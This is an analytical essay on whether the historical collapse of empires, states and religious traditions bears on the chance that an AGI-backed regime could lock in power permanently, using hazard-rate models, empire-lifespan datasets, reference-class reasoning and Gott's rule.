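# Does the fall of past regimes tell us whether AI could make one permanent?

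## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In writing on the long-term future, lock-in is a state in which some important feature of society, such as who rules or which values guide it, has become very likely to persist for a very long time. Much of the current interest in it comes from AI. Several researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let a government hold on to its power or its goals far longer than any government has managed so far. The obvious doubt comes from history. Every past empire and dictatorship either fell or is still young on the scale of millions of years, which is the scale some of these researchers have in mind. People disagree about how much that record matters for a regime equipped with AGI. (A regime is the set of people and rules that decides who governs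 a state. It can outlive a single ruler, and it can end while the state survives.)

### The two arguments

People who start from the record reason roughly like this:

1. Every past regime ended, changed into something else, or is still young on the scale of millions of years.
2. Past regimes are a fair sample for judging future ones, including regimes equipped with advanced AI.
3. If an outcome never occurred in a large and fair sample, it is very improbable in the next case.
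4. So a permanent regime is very improbable.

We call this the record argument. Writers on lock-in mostly state it in order to answer it. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), raises it as a natural objection, asking why we should expect civilisation to stop changing when it has always been in flux. The blogger Westenberg does endorse a similar argument, appealing to "the pattern that has held for every empire", but uses it to dispute the permanence of today's AI companies, not of any state.

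The reply is a mechanism argument, meaning one that names the causes of an outcome and says how they would operate or disappear:

1. Past regimes ended through a short list of causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, technological or social change that favoured new values, and rebellion from within.
2. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes, or shrink it to almost nothing.
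3. Once the causes of an outcome are gone, its past frequency is no guide to the future.
4. So the record does not apply to a regime equipped with advanced AI.

The list of causes comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who make the case at length in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Their conclusion is milder than the one above. They hold that past instability is not "strong evidence that stability will be impossible", and they mostly argue that lock-in is feasible, leaving aside how likely it is. MacAskill compares society to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The analogy shows that constant change so far doesn't mean that change will continue forever. But society could instead resemble the weather, which never settles, and MacAskill has to rely on the claims about causes to show that it is more like the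 roulette wheel.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the old regimes fell, but they disagree about whether those regimes are a fair sample. Even if every premise of the mechanism argument were true, it would only justify discarding the evidence against permanent regimes, without providing any evidence for them.

### What would persist, and for how long

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as an event. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats things like the weather as random. The word more commonly means the lasting state that follows such a drop in uncertainty.

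They chose this wording over one from the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The problem is that whether a change is impossible depends on who is trying to make it. A dictator might be able to loosen the system but never want to, and MacAskill regards such cases as central.

The definition leaves open what persists. It could be a ruler, a regime, a state or a religion, and these can last for very different lengths of time. Francisco Franco died in 1975 and his regime was gone within a few years, but the Spanish state carried on, and the Catholicism he promoted was many centuries older than all three. Writers on AI and lock-in differ on which of these they mean and on how long it would have to last. The table below covers the two Forethought works and three others: 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*,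 an article from a careers-advice organisation; Holden Karnofsky's essay *Weak point in "most important century"*; and *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, a group that works on lock-in.

| Source | What persists | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | A totalitarian regime | Centuries or millennia, perhaps forever |
| *Here Are The Pathways* | Some feature of the world, typically a harmful part of human culture | Centuries, millennia or longer |
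| Karnofsky | Who is in power, or which religions and ideologies dominate | Indefinitely, plausibly billions of years |
| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | An institution and the values it pursues | At least millions of years, plausibly trillions |
| MacAskill | Values, more than any person or regime | A meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan |

So the two sides can easily end up arguing about different things. Someone who points out that every empire fell is talking about regimes that lasted decades or centuries. That doesn't directly answer MacAskill, who allows that the form of government might change dramatically while its original values keep shaping the future. A sceptic may also be right that no regime will last a million years, but one could still last a thousand, and a thousand years of totalitarian rule would meet the definition that 80,000 Hours uses.

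### Forecasting from past cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The members privately guessed that a draft would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. The base rates, as Fox recalled them, were that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished the book eight years later.

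A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster picks as comparable. Fox's class, teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, is hard to dispute. For a regime run with AGI, the class could be all governments, only dictatorships, empires, or long-lived institutions such as churches that never governed a state, and each choice can give a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) distinguishes the traditional problem, which concerns a single individual probability, from the one that arises when someone makes many predictions at once. Predicting the fate of the first AGI-backed regime is a problem of the traditional kind, and there is no series of similar forecasts to test the choice of class.

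The outside view originally meant forecasting from the outcomes of a reference class, a set of similar past cases, while setting aside the details of the case at hand. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo lists many other things people now call by that name, including deference to experts and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. "None of these 300 regimes lasted a thousand years" would be an outside view in the original sense, but "Permanent dictatorship sounds like science fiction" is not. Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on a few cases that are less similar. It's debatable whether the Roman Empire offers a reference class or an analogy.

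The inside view is forecasting from the causes and details of the case at hand. The textbook team used it when they extrapolated from the chapters they had already written. According to Kahneman, their forecast was wrong because nobody could foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that slowed the work. Each way a plan could fail may be too unlikely to anticipate, but some failure is still likely. This seems a serious worry for the mechanism argument, since a scheme for holding power forever is also a plan. But the comparison is limited, because the textbook team had no tool for getting rid of illness or bureaucracy, while the claim about AGI is that it would get rid of the usual causes of failure.

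Kahneman advises combining the two views by starting from the base rate and adjusting. To guess the height of a woman in New York, for example, you would start with the average for women in the city, then raise your guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Defenders of the mechanism argument want to abandon the base rate instead of adjusting from it.

### Hazard rates and survival

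States have existed for only about five thousand years, so no regime has had the chance to last a million. Past cases can give a rate at which regimes end, but a forecaster has to extrapolate from that rate to estimate the odds of one lasting a million years.

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that something ends, given that it has lasted so far. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that it still exists after t years. To last t years a regime must get through each year in turn, so if h is small and never changes, the yearly chances of survival multiply to give

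S(t) = exp(−ht),

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Suppose a regime has a hazard of 1 percent a year. Its chance of lasting a century is exp(−1), or 37 percent, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. For a million years, the chance is a decimal point followed by more than four thousand zeros. To give the regime even odds of lasting that long, AGI would have to cut the hazard to about 1 in 1.4 million a year, a reduction of more than 14,000-fold. If AGI removed 99 percent of the causes of failure, the residual hazard, meaning what is left after some causes have gone, would be 0.01 percent a year. The regime would then have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, but practically no chance of lasting a million.

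A constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that a regime that has stood for two centuries is exactly as likely to fall next year as one founded yesterday. Real hazards may not be constant, and a regime's odds of lasting depend heavily on whether they are. MacAskill describes a path to permanence, "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers secure 10 years in power, use them to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Suppose for illustration that each stage carries a 10 percent chance of failure. In the first decade, this regime is about as likely to fall as the one with the 1 percent hazard. But seventeen stages cover 1.3 million years, and the regime has a 17 percent chance (0.9 to the seventeenth power) of surviving them all. So a forecaster needs to know whether the hazard keeps falling with age, but data on regimes that lasted decades or centuries can't show what happens over the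 next million years.

The same mathematics also gives some support to the expectation of lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year could easily not happen in five thousand years, yet it would be a near certainty over a hundred thousand. On this view, each regime that falls is followed by another chance of a permanent one. But nobody has shown that the yearly chance is constant, or that it is above zero.

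### Screening off

The claim that the record stops mattering once we know about AI has an exact form in probability theory. Write P(L | M) for the probability of L given that M is true. Then M screens off H from L when

P(L | M, H) = P(L | M).

Once M is known, learning H no longer changes the probability of L. The term "screens off" is used in the study of causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, a common cause screens off the correlation between two events when the events are uncorrelated given that cause.

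Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives an everyday example in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A garden sprinkler runs during 10 percent of the night, and when it is running there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9 percent. Once you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90 percent, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because the time was useful only as evidence of whether the sprinkler was on.

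Let L be the claim that this AGI-backed regime lasts a million years, H the record of past regimes, and M the claim that AGI has removed the causes that ended them. The mechanism argument succeeds only if M captures everything in H that bears on L. If dew also forms at night, the hour matters even to someone who knows about the sprinkler, because night can then make the sidewalk slippery in a second way. In the same way, if the list of causes behind M is incomplete, H still bears on L even for someone who accepts M, because the record reflects every cause that operated, including those no historian has identified. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their list is not exhaustive. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that a good argument never completely screens off an expert's authority, because the expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out.

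M also has to be known to be true, and at present it is a conjecture. Someone who gives M a 30 percent chance, and thinks L has a 50 percent chance if M is true and almost none otherwise, should put L at about 15 percent. The historical record can lower the 30 percent, since a long history of failed attempts to make power permanent is some reason to doubt that the next attempt has removed every cause of failure. The record also helps estimate the chance of L if M is false, because the old base rates still apply in that case.

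The equation is also not enough by itself, because it can hold when both sides are tiny. If AGI removed every cause on the list and left a residual hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, the record might provide no further information, but the regime would still almost certainly fall long before a million years had passed.

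## How long empires and states have lasted

Most base rates for how long political power lasts come from datasets of empires and premodern states. Researchers have used them to estimate how long a typical state lasts and whether its yearly risk of ending changes with age. The second estimate matters more for lock-in, because the odds of a regime becoming permanent depend heavily on whether its yearly risk keeps falling as it ages.

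### Three datasets

In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman analysed 41 empires from between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern expected if an empire's chance of ending in a given year doesn't depend on its age. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reprints all 41 lifetimes, which range from 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen of Central Asia to 1,000 years for Elam, in what is now Iran. Just over half of the empires lasted 130 years or less.

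Arbesman took these figures from the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires on historical maps. Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) defines an empire's duration as the time it spent at more than half of its stable maximum size, rather than the time from its founding to its fall. Byzantium, which historians usually date from 330 to 1453, therefore has a duration of only 350 years.

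Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with the start and end dates of 168 empires from the last five thousand years. The mean lifetime was 298 years and the median 210. In an exponential distribution, the median is about 69 percent of the mean, which would be 207 years here, and the standard deviation equals the mean. Ciliberti's standard deviation was 310 years. The lifetimes also passed a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of fit, with a p-value of 0.71. Arbesman and Ciliberti both therefore concluded that the hazard is memoryless, meaning that an empire's risk of ending doesn't change with its age.

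*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found instead that a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to work out how the risk of death changes with age. Its main source was the Mortality of States dataset (MOROS), from which it took 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the study also used 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. Both datasets showed the same pattern.

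### Why only one of them finds ageing

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of empires that reached each age and the share expected to under the exponential distribution. Ciliberti's p-value of 0.71 means that if the hazard were constant, as that distribution assumes, about 71 percent of samples this size would show a gap at least as large as the one observed.

That does not mean there is a 71 percent chance that the hazard is constant. Ciliberti calls the result strong evidence for the exponential model, but concedes in a footnote that a high p-value shows only a lack of significant evidence against it. Other curves could pass too. With 168 cases, the test rejects a curve at the usual 5 percent threshold only if the largest gap between the curve and the data exceeds about 10 percentage points. If an empire's risk doubled over its first two centuries and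 then stayed level, the largest gap from an exponential curve with the same mean lifetime would be about 7 points, so the test would usually miss the difference. With only 41 empires, as in Arbesman's data, the gap would have to exceed about 20 points. Ciliberti also set the curve using the mean of the same 168 lifetimes, which makes a good fit more likely, although correcting for this would probably not change the test's result.

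Small samples can't be the whole explanation. If the risk started near zero and climbed steadily for two centuries, the gap would be about 17 points, and Ciliberti's test would very probably have detected it. So the datasets must differ, most likely in their short-lived states. Ciliberti's list includes several states that lasted only a few years, among them the Third Reich and the First Mexican Empire. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, uses a stricter rule, which requires a state to have institutions that could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's empire that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify.

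Short-lived states may also be missing because nobody knows about them. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, points out that a state which collapsed within a few years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find, and that historians may class it as an uprising instead of a state. Seshat's compilers mostly sampled history once a century, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates could easily drop out. Wand built a model in which the true hazard never changes but the chance that a state appears in the data grows with its lifetime t:

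observed frequency of t ∝ exp(−at) × [1 − exp(−bt)].

Here a is the constant hazard, and b sets how quickly a state's chance of appearing in the data rises towards 1 with its lifetime. The first factor makes long lifetimes rare, and the second removes most of the very short ones. The resulting distribution has a hump, which makes young states look unusually safe.

Wand compared this model with the ageing model of Scheffer and colleagues using the Akaike information criterion, a score for how well a model fits given its number of parameters. On MOROS the two scores differed by about 1.1, which is negligible. On Seshat the ageing model did somewhat better, though Wand's was still reasonably accurate. If missing data can reproduce the ageing result almost exactly, MOROS is weak evidence that states age, though Wand doesn't claim to have refuted that result.

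The civilisations on an older list by Luke Kemp, who compiled MOROS and co-wrote the ageing paper, also show no ageing. In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper took 87 civilisations from this list, published in 2019, and found that a constant risk of 0.35 percent a year fitted them well. That corresponds to a mean lifetime of about 290 years, close to Ciliberti's.

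The dispute concerns only a state's first two centuries, so it matters less for whether a regime could last millennia. Scheffer and colleagues also find a roughly constant risk after that, which their paper, *The vulnerability of aging states*, presents as the reason some states could persist for millennia. None of these analyses finds that the risk falls as a state gets older, which MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires. But so few states lasted more than a thousand years that a fall in risk at that age would be hard to detect.

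### Extrapolating the curve

Under a constant hazard, the hazard rate is one divided by the mean lifetime. With Ciliberti's mean of 298 years, the chance of lasting t years is

S(t) = exp(−t/298).

For 1,000 years this gives exp(−3.36), or about 3.5 percent. For 10,000 years it gives exp(−33.6), or about 3 in 10¹⁵.

The first figure, 3.5 percent, roughly fits the data. It implies that about six of the 168 empires should have lasted a thousand years, and at least five did: the Pandyan dynasty in south India, Elam, the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire and the Republic of Venice. The second figure, 3 in 10¹⁵, cannot be tested, since the oldest cases lasted about 2,000 years. It assumes that the hazard stays constant for five times longer than anyone has observed.

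The curve may fit poorly even at 2,000 years. It implies 0.2 empires of that age, but the data contain two, the Pandyan dynasty and Elam. This barely affects the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, because two cases out of 168 make a gap of only about one percentage point. The risk may fall at great ages, but these two cases are too uncertain to establish that. Arbesman's list gives Elam half as long a duration, and Kemp left Elam out of MOROS, along with 29 other polities whose dates were too uncertain or whose statehood was in doubt.

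The table shows how much depends on the curve. The first two columns assume a constant hazard, the first using Arbesman's mean and the second using Ciliberti's. The third uses an invented curve that matches Ciliberti's for the first 1,000 years. After that, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to age, so a 2,000-year-old empire has half the yearly risk of a 1,000-year-old one.

| Chance of lasting at least | Constant hazard, mean 220 years | Constant hazard, mean 298 years | Hazard falls after 1,000 years |
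|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2,000 years | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 years | 2 in 10²⁰ | 3 in 10¹⁵ | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷⁴ | about 1 in 10¹⁴⁵⁷ | 3 in 10¹² |

The three columns differ by a factor of about three at 1,000 years. At 10,000 years the second and third differ by a factor of nearly six billion, even though the curves behind them fit the data almost equally well. The record therefore gives a usable base rate of a few percent for a thousand-year regime, but the estimate for a million-year regime depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster picks. The alternative curve still makes a million-year regime extremely unlikely, but a curve with a faster-falling hazard would not.

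### When does a state end?

Anyone who compiles such a dataset needs a rule for when one state ends and another begins. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and duration of empires*, asks whether the Soviet Union was the same empire as tsarist Russia, and whether Byzantium was the same as Rome. These questions have no obviously correct answer, and the customary answers differ between regions. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire as one state and the Byzantine Empire as another, each lasting a little over a thousand years, but counts every Chinese dynasty separately.

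The estimated hazard depends heavily on what counts as an end. *The Imperial Roots of Global Trade* (Gokmen, Vermeulen and Vézina, 2017), which uses an earlier version of the same dataset, dates the Roman Empire from 800 BC to AD 476. It counts neither the expulsion of the kings nor the fall of the Republic as an end. But it lists China's Han, Jin, Sui, Tang, Song, Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties separately, and they lasted 233 years on average. If we applied the Roman approach to China, we could treat these eight dynasties as a single empire that lasted, with interruptions, from 206 BC to 1912. We would then count one ending in about 2,100 years instead of eight in about 1,900 years of rule, and the estimated hazard would drop by almost 90 percent.

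Ciliberti doesn't expect such choices to matter much, because the overall results are robust. That seems right for any single choice. Merging Rome and Byzantium, for example, would create an empire that lasted about 2,250 years, but it would hardly change the mean of the 168 lifetimes. However, applying a different rule to the whole dataset could change the mean a great deal.

Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires: Growth-Decline Curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.*, proposes that an empire is over once a breakdown lasts more than 30 percent of the time the empire had previously stood, but admits that the threshold is rather arbitrary. An empire's recorded duration can also depend heavily on whether it is judged to be the same empire after a conquest, as in Egypt. The Hyksos, a people with a base in Syria, conquered Egypt in about 1650 BC and gradually adopted its culture. Taagepera counts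 them as foreign, so Arbesman's list has a Middle Empire of 300 years and a New Empire of 500. If we instead regard the Hyksos as quickly assimilated, the two become what Taagepera calls "a single empire of record duration".

The 30 percent rule also favours older empires. An empire that has stood for a thousand years counts as surviving a breakdown of almost three centuries, while one that has stood for fifty years counts as ended after fifteen. The rule may therefore make old empires look more resilient than they were, and it could hide ageing in Arbesman's data.

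As a count of collapses, MOROS has the opposite problem and includes too much. Kemp records an end whenever historians generally see a major change in a state's form, function or sovereignty. That includes Rome's change from republic to empire, and Chinese dynastic changes in which a warlord or a coup replaced the ruling house and left much else in place. Kemp regards separating real collapses from such replacements as an important next step. Even a real collapse can have more than one plausible date. Crusaders partitioned Constantinople's territory in 1204, and the Turks took the city in 1453. Resilience notes that the researchers gave a range of estimates for cases like this.

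How long rule lasted in imperial China depends on whether we count reigns, dynasties or the office of emperor. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* describes a study of the emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911, whose reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. Dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, according to a press release from Washington State University, which employs one of the ageing paper's co-authors. The office of emperor lasted more than 2,100 years. Religions and traditions can last longer still. Reigns are the closest comparison for a dictator who never leaves, and dynasties for a ruling party or family. The office is the closest comparison for a system of government that stays the same whoever runs it, though its figure comes from a single case. None of the three was permanent, since the office of emperor ended too.

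Most of these datasets measure how long empires and states lasted, not regimes. Taagepera counts successive polities with different political regimes as one if they held basically the same territory, and so treats Russia as a continuous state since Muscovy and doesn't count the revolution of 1917 as its end. Since a state often outlives several regimes, a base rate taken from states will tend to make regimes look more durable than they are.

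### From premodern states to modern ones

Scheffer and colleagues ended their analysis at 1800. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Marten Scheffer explains that many recent states still exist, and that the dynamics of states have become fundamentally different in modern times. Survival analysis can include states that still exist by treating their current age as a minimum lifespan. The change in dynamics is harder to account for. Scheffer suggests that modern technology and international economic ties may make states more stable, and says it is unclear whether today's states follow the same pattern as earlier ones.

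Elsewhere Scheffer puts more weight on continuity, telling Washington State University that "mechanisms that destabilized past societies remain relevant today". Scheffer and colleagues list environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from the population as possible mechanisms. Modern states have all of these. Greater interconnection could even make things worse, since Resilience quotes a warning that instability in a superpower could set off failures in other countries. But the survival analysis can't settle any of this, because start and end dates don't show why states ended. To decide whether the old hazard applies to a modern state, a forecaster has to reason about causes, which means taking the inside view. Scheffer also reports that the form of government made very little difference to a state's chances of survival, which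 would be useful if it held for modern states too.

The long-run trend gives the record argument some support. Rulers' means of control improved enormously over the period these datasets cover. Taagepera finds sudden increases in the size of the largest empires around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and links them to the rise of cities, better ways of delegating power, and faster communication. Yet he finds no change over 5,000 years in how long large polities stayed above half their peak size, with a median of 130 years. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, a chapter in the 2024 book *More People, Fewer States*, also finds no increase in duration. It gives a typical figure of 180 years for the top empires and 100 when lesser states are included. The measurements are rough, and Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that the sources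 readily available in English in the 1970s were very Eurocentric. Still, a large effect of technology on duration should have shown up, and neither study finds one.

One possible reason is that rivals acquired the same technologies. Ciliberti explains the constant hazard similarly. Because an empire competes with its neighbours for the same resources, it has to keep adapting to hold its position, and past success gives it no lasting protection. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. If this explanation is correct, the hazard of about one in 300 a year applies to empires with competitors, and a regime without any could face a very different hazard.

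## Religions and traditions that did not fall: which past cases should count

Roughly one in 300 empires has ended each year, but some religions and moral traditions are several times older than a typical empire. Anyone who extends the record argument from states to ideologies has to claim that these traditions also eventually changed or fell. Confucianism, the Catholic Church and Judaism are good tests of that claim because all three lasted around two thousand years and survived by very different means.

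### Three long-lived traditions

Confucianism began as one of several rival philosophies in China's Hundred Schools of Thought period. In 221 BC the Qin, who favoured a harsher doctrine called Legalism, conquered the whole country. They burned books and executed scholars, but their dynasty collapsed after 15 years. MacAskill, in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* (2022), follows the historian Liang Cai in dating the rise of Confucianism to Emperor Xuan, in the first century BC. Twelve Confucians reached leading positions during Xuan's 25-year reign, compared with only six in half a century under Emperor Wu, whom older histories credit with Confucianism's rise.

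Later dynasties kept Confucianism as a philosophy of government, with varying enthusiasm, until the monarchy fell in 1912. For much of that time, officials had to pass examinations on the Confucian classics, so ambitious families made their sons memorise them. The content changed over time, and from 1313 the examiners followed the commentaries of Zhu Xi, who had reworked the tradition in the twelfth century. The doctrine outlived every dynasty that adopted it, but it did not keep any one family on the throne. Mao's government later suppressed it, though the video channel A Happier World reports that it is now reviving.

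The Catholic Church has kept the office of bishop of Rome and still uses a creed from the fourth century. Popes appoint the cardinals who elect the next pope, so each generation of leaders picks its successors. The Church has also used force, as in the thirteenth century, when a crusade and royal persecution destroyed the Cathars, a rival Christian movement in southern France. But it lost its territories in central Italy in 1870, and in the 1960s it endorsed a right to religious freedom that earlier popes had condemned. Its control over believers was also often weak. A papal bull of 1537 forbade the enslavement of Indigenous Americans, but colonists evidently ignored it.

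Judaism lost its central institution when the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70, which ended animal sacrifice. Rabbis rebuilt the religion around law, prayer and study, and for most of the next nineteen centuries it had no state or army to protect it. Families, schools and community courts kept it going, along with texts that scholars copied and argued over. Some of those texts still seem to influence opinion. MacAskill cites a passage in the Babylonian Talmud that describes an embryo in its first forty days as mere water, which may help explain why Jews tend to be more accepting of embryo research than Catholics.

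Whether these traditions failed depends on how much change counts as failure. If any change counts, they all failed many times, but so would nearly any AI-backed regime, including ones MacAskill would regard as locked in. If a religion survives as long as it keeps its name, hardly any of the big ones has failed. A fair test has to specify in advance which feature must last, because a tradition can lose some features and keep others. Temple sacrifice ended, but millions of people still keep the Jewish dietary laws. The pope lost almost all of his territory but kept his office. So the claim that every ideology eventually changed is true only if any change counts, and change of that kind doesn't rule out lock-in.

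### Cases that are still running

The Catholic Church is about 2,000 years old, so we don't yet know whether it will last 10,000. Statisticians call a case like this a censored observation. As with states that still exist, its age so far is only a minimum lifetime. The estimate would be biased downwards if we counted the Church as a failure and upwards if we counted it as permanent.

When the hazard is constant, the standard estimate is the number of endings divided by the total years observed, including the years of cases that are still running. If we count the Church and post-Temple Judaism as roughly 2,000 years each, with no endings, the estimated hazard is zero. That is too confident, because a hazard as high as 1 in 1,300 a year would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no endings in 4,000 years. At that hazard, a tradition has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of lasting 10,000 years,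 while at a hazard of zero it is certain to. We can't determine from two survivors which hazard is nearer the truth.

Confucianism ended as a state doctrine in 1912. Counting it gives one ending in about 6,000 years across the three cases, a hazard rate about one-twentieth that of empires. But this figure is far too low for ideologies in general, because all three cases were selected for having lasted. A fair sample would include the Cathars, the Mohists (the Confucians' main rivals during the Hundred Schools period), and many sects that left no trace.

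Long-lived traditions therefore weaken the record argument most at the scale of a thousand years, because they have clearly lasted that long. No tradition has lasted a million years, but none began early enough to have done so, so the third step of the record argument doesn't apply at that scale.

### "Early plasticity, later rigidity"

MacAskill draws a more ambitious lesson from such cases, which is that history often shows "early plasticity, later rigidity". By this he means that an institution or culture is easy to shape while it is forming and hard to change afterwards, and he compares society to molten glass that can cool and set. China was still easy to shape during the Hundred Schools period, but by the Song dynasty, which began in AD 960, it had become firmly Confucian. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a period like the Hundred Schools, and that AI could end it.

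The US Constitution is another of his examples. Delegates drafted it in about four months in 1787, and the states ratified ten amendments within a few years. Since 1971 they have ratified only one, which Congress had proposed in 1789. It became law in 1992 because Gregory Watson, a Texas undergraduate, noticed that it had no deadline and campaigned for it. The contents of the New Testament also took time to become fixed. The Codex Sinaiticus, a Greek Bible from the fourth century, contains two books that later Bibles leave out.

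MacAskill removed a section on persistence studies, a field that traces present-day attitudes to events centuries ago, after critics attacked the field's methods and a review he commissioned left him unconvinced. Even so, he puts the chance that values lock in at some point at more than 80 percent, provided civilisation survives that long, and the chance of it happening this century at more than 10 percent. The historical cases can't support these estimates by themselves, because they show values lasting for only thousands of years.

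The philosopher Eric Schliesser attacks the historical pattern itself in a Crooked Timber blog post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022). He complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity, or much evidence that the present is especially plastic. In places MacAskill's book even describes the modern world as homogeneous. The objection seems right to me about using the pattern to forecast. Without an independent measure, a historian can only tell that a culture had become rigid by seeing that it didn't change, so rigidity can't explain why it didn't.

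The rigid periods in China and the United States also ended, and each was followed by another period of plasticity. China abolished the Confucian examinations in 1905 and the monarchy in 1912. The American Civil War led to three constitutional amendments, one of which abolished slavery.

Schliesser also argues that MacAskill neglects institutions and treats technology as the main cause of lock-in. The Hundred Schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no single empire could impose a doctrine. On this reading, Chinese thought lost its variety because China was politically unified, not because the ideas had grown old. Schliesser points out that, by MacAskill's own account, most of the long-lasting examples spread by conquest. Judaism after AD 70 is a clear exception. Writing preserved old doctrines but also led to a great many new ones, so technology doesn't always make values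 more uniform. This doesn't refute the narrower claim that a government could use AI to enforce one set of values, but it does mean that the outcome depends on who governs and what checks they face.

### One regime, many reference classes

A forecaster who accepts all these cases as evidence still has to decide which of them resemble a regime equipped with AGI. In Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, MacAskill says that different institutions decay at different rates. A company among the 200 largest has a half-life of about ten years, similar to the reigns of Chinese emperors, while Oxford and Cambridge have lasted some 800 years and religious institutions can last even longer. An AGI-backed regime might have a ruler like an emperor, a corporate structure and an official creed, and so belong to all of these classes at once.

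Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every informative account of probability, including those that define it as a rational degree of belief. Hájek's partial solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. There is a probability of lasting a thousand years given that something is an empire, and another given that it is a religion, and these don't conflict. But Hájek concedes that a forecaster still has to decide which one to act on. More data on empires and religions would make both estimates more precise but wouldn't show which to use. Roth and Tolbert likewise conclude that purely statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case.

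The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that still has enough members. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott provides a good illustration in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), with three 95 percent intervals for how much longer Bill Clinton would remain president as of 27 May 1993:

| Information used | Further days in office |
|---|---|
| Only that Clinton had served 127 days | 3 to 4,953 |
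| How long earlier presidents served | 72 to 4,295 |
| Constitutional rules, plus past rates of death, resignation, re-election and so on | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left after 2,795 days, so all three intervals were correct, but the last was by far the most useful. It depended on knowing about a mechanism, term limits, and on having some forty earlier presidents to count, whereas there are no earlier AGI-backed regimes to count.

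### Gott's rule

The first of those intervals comes from a rule that Gott published in 1993, which needs no reference class. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), Gott traces the rule to his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special, so there was a 50 percent chance that he was there during the middle half of the wall's lifetime. In that case, the wall would have between 2⅔ and 24 years left. It came down 20 years after his visit.

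In general, suppose you come across something of age T at a random point in its total lifetime. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing will last at least t more years exactly when that fraction is no greater than T/(T + t), so

P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t).

Under Gott's rule, a 300-year-old regime has a 300/10,300 chance, or about 2.9 percent, of lasting another 10,000 years, and about a 1 in 3,300 chance of lasting another million. Under the exponential curve fitted to Ciliberti's empires, its chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 3 in 10¹⁵.

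The two approaches give nearly the same chance that the regime will end soon. Gott's rule implies a yearly hazard of 1/T for a regime of age T, so a 300-year-old regime has a 1 in 300 chance of ending in the coming year, much as the empire data suggest. But under Gott's rule the hazard keeps falling as the regime ages. This is a pessimistic version of MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", because the regime always has a 50 percent chance of failing before its age doubles.

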